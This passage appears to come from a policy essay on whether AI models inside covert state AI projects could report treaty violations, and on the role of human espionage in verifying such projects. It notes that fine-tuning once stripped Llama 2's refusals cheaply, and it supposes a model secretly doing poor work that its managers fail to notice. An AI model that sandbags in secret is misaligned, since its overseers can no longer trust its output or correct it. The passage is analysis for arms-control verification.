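Whoever holds the weights can also retrain the model. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed nearly all the refusals from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Newer safeguards may be harder to remove, but a state project would have far more money and time. It could also keep the model off the internet so that it couldn't report the project to outsiders. Secretly doing poor work might last longer than openly refusing, because managers can't easily train away behavior they haven't noticed.

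A project with a thousand engineers has roughly a thousand separate chances of being reported. Replacing them with a thousand copies of one model doesn't preserve those chances, because the copies share the same weights, so if retraining stops one copy from reporting, it probably stops them all.

False reports would be a problem even if models kept their training to report violations. Suppose people use a reporting model for ten million lawful tasks a year, and it wrongly flags one in every 100,000 as a violation. Inspectors would receive 100 false reports a year, five times the number of challenge inspections that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows in one country each year. Pranksters and rival governments could cause more by staging violations. Inspectors would do better to treat a model's report as a reason to ask for records than as grounds for a search.

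Questioning AI systems has one advantage over questioning staff, which is that close monitoring of AI raises fewer moral and legal objections, as Scher notes. Inspectors could read everything a declared company's models wrote at work, while few engineers would accept the same scrutiny. This would help detect cheating by a known company but would not help find an undeclared site.

### What is one human source worth?

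*Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan 2026), published in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make human sources more valuable. Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, expects AI to make other kinds of spying cheap enough for every government to do well. An intelligence agency would then gain its advantage from information only people can provide, such as a leader's intentions or the contents of a computer with no outside connection. A covert AI project would probably keep its work on such computers.

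Mulligan also expects governments to hide real information among fakes. If a state produced ten fake phone calls for every real one, eavesdroppers would learn little, but an insider might know which calls were real. If AI makes electronic messages less secure, old methods such as leaving a package at an agreed spot may become more useful.

People who work on AI may also be unusually open to being approached as sources. Mulligan writes that many potential sources have mixed feelings about their work, and that some care much more about the danger of AI than about which country wins. They might talk to someone who could convince them that their information would make AI safer.

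But Mulligan concedes that, other things being equal, human spying is worth less overall when fewer people have access to secrets. A source inside a project of 70 people might be more valuable than one inside a project of 250, but an agency would have fewer people to approach. AI surveillance would also make those people harder to meet unnoticed. Cameras and small drones could follow each of them all day, and software could find a brief encounter with a stranger in weeks of footage.

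AI would also help impostors. Curveball, the Iraqi defector who lied about mobile weapons laboratories, had to make up his own story. Someone like him could now use a model to write the story, keep it consistent through months of questioning and produce matching photographs. An agency would need to confirm the story independently, and would have fewer people to ask if the project had a small staff. The agency would probably find it easier to win the trust of frontier researchers while thousands of them still work in the open than after a covert project has hired 20 and isolated them.
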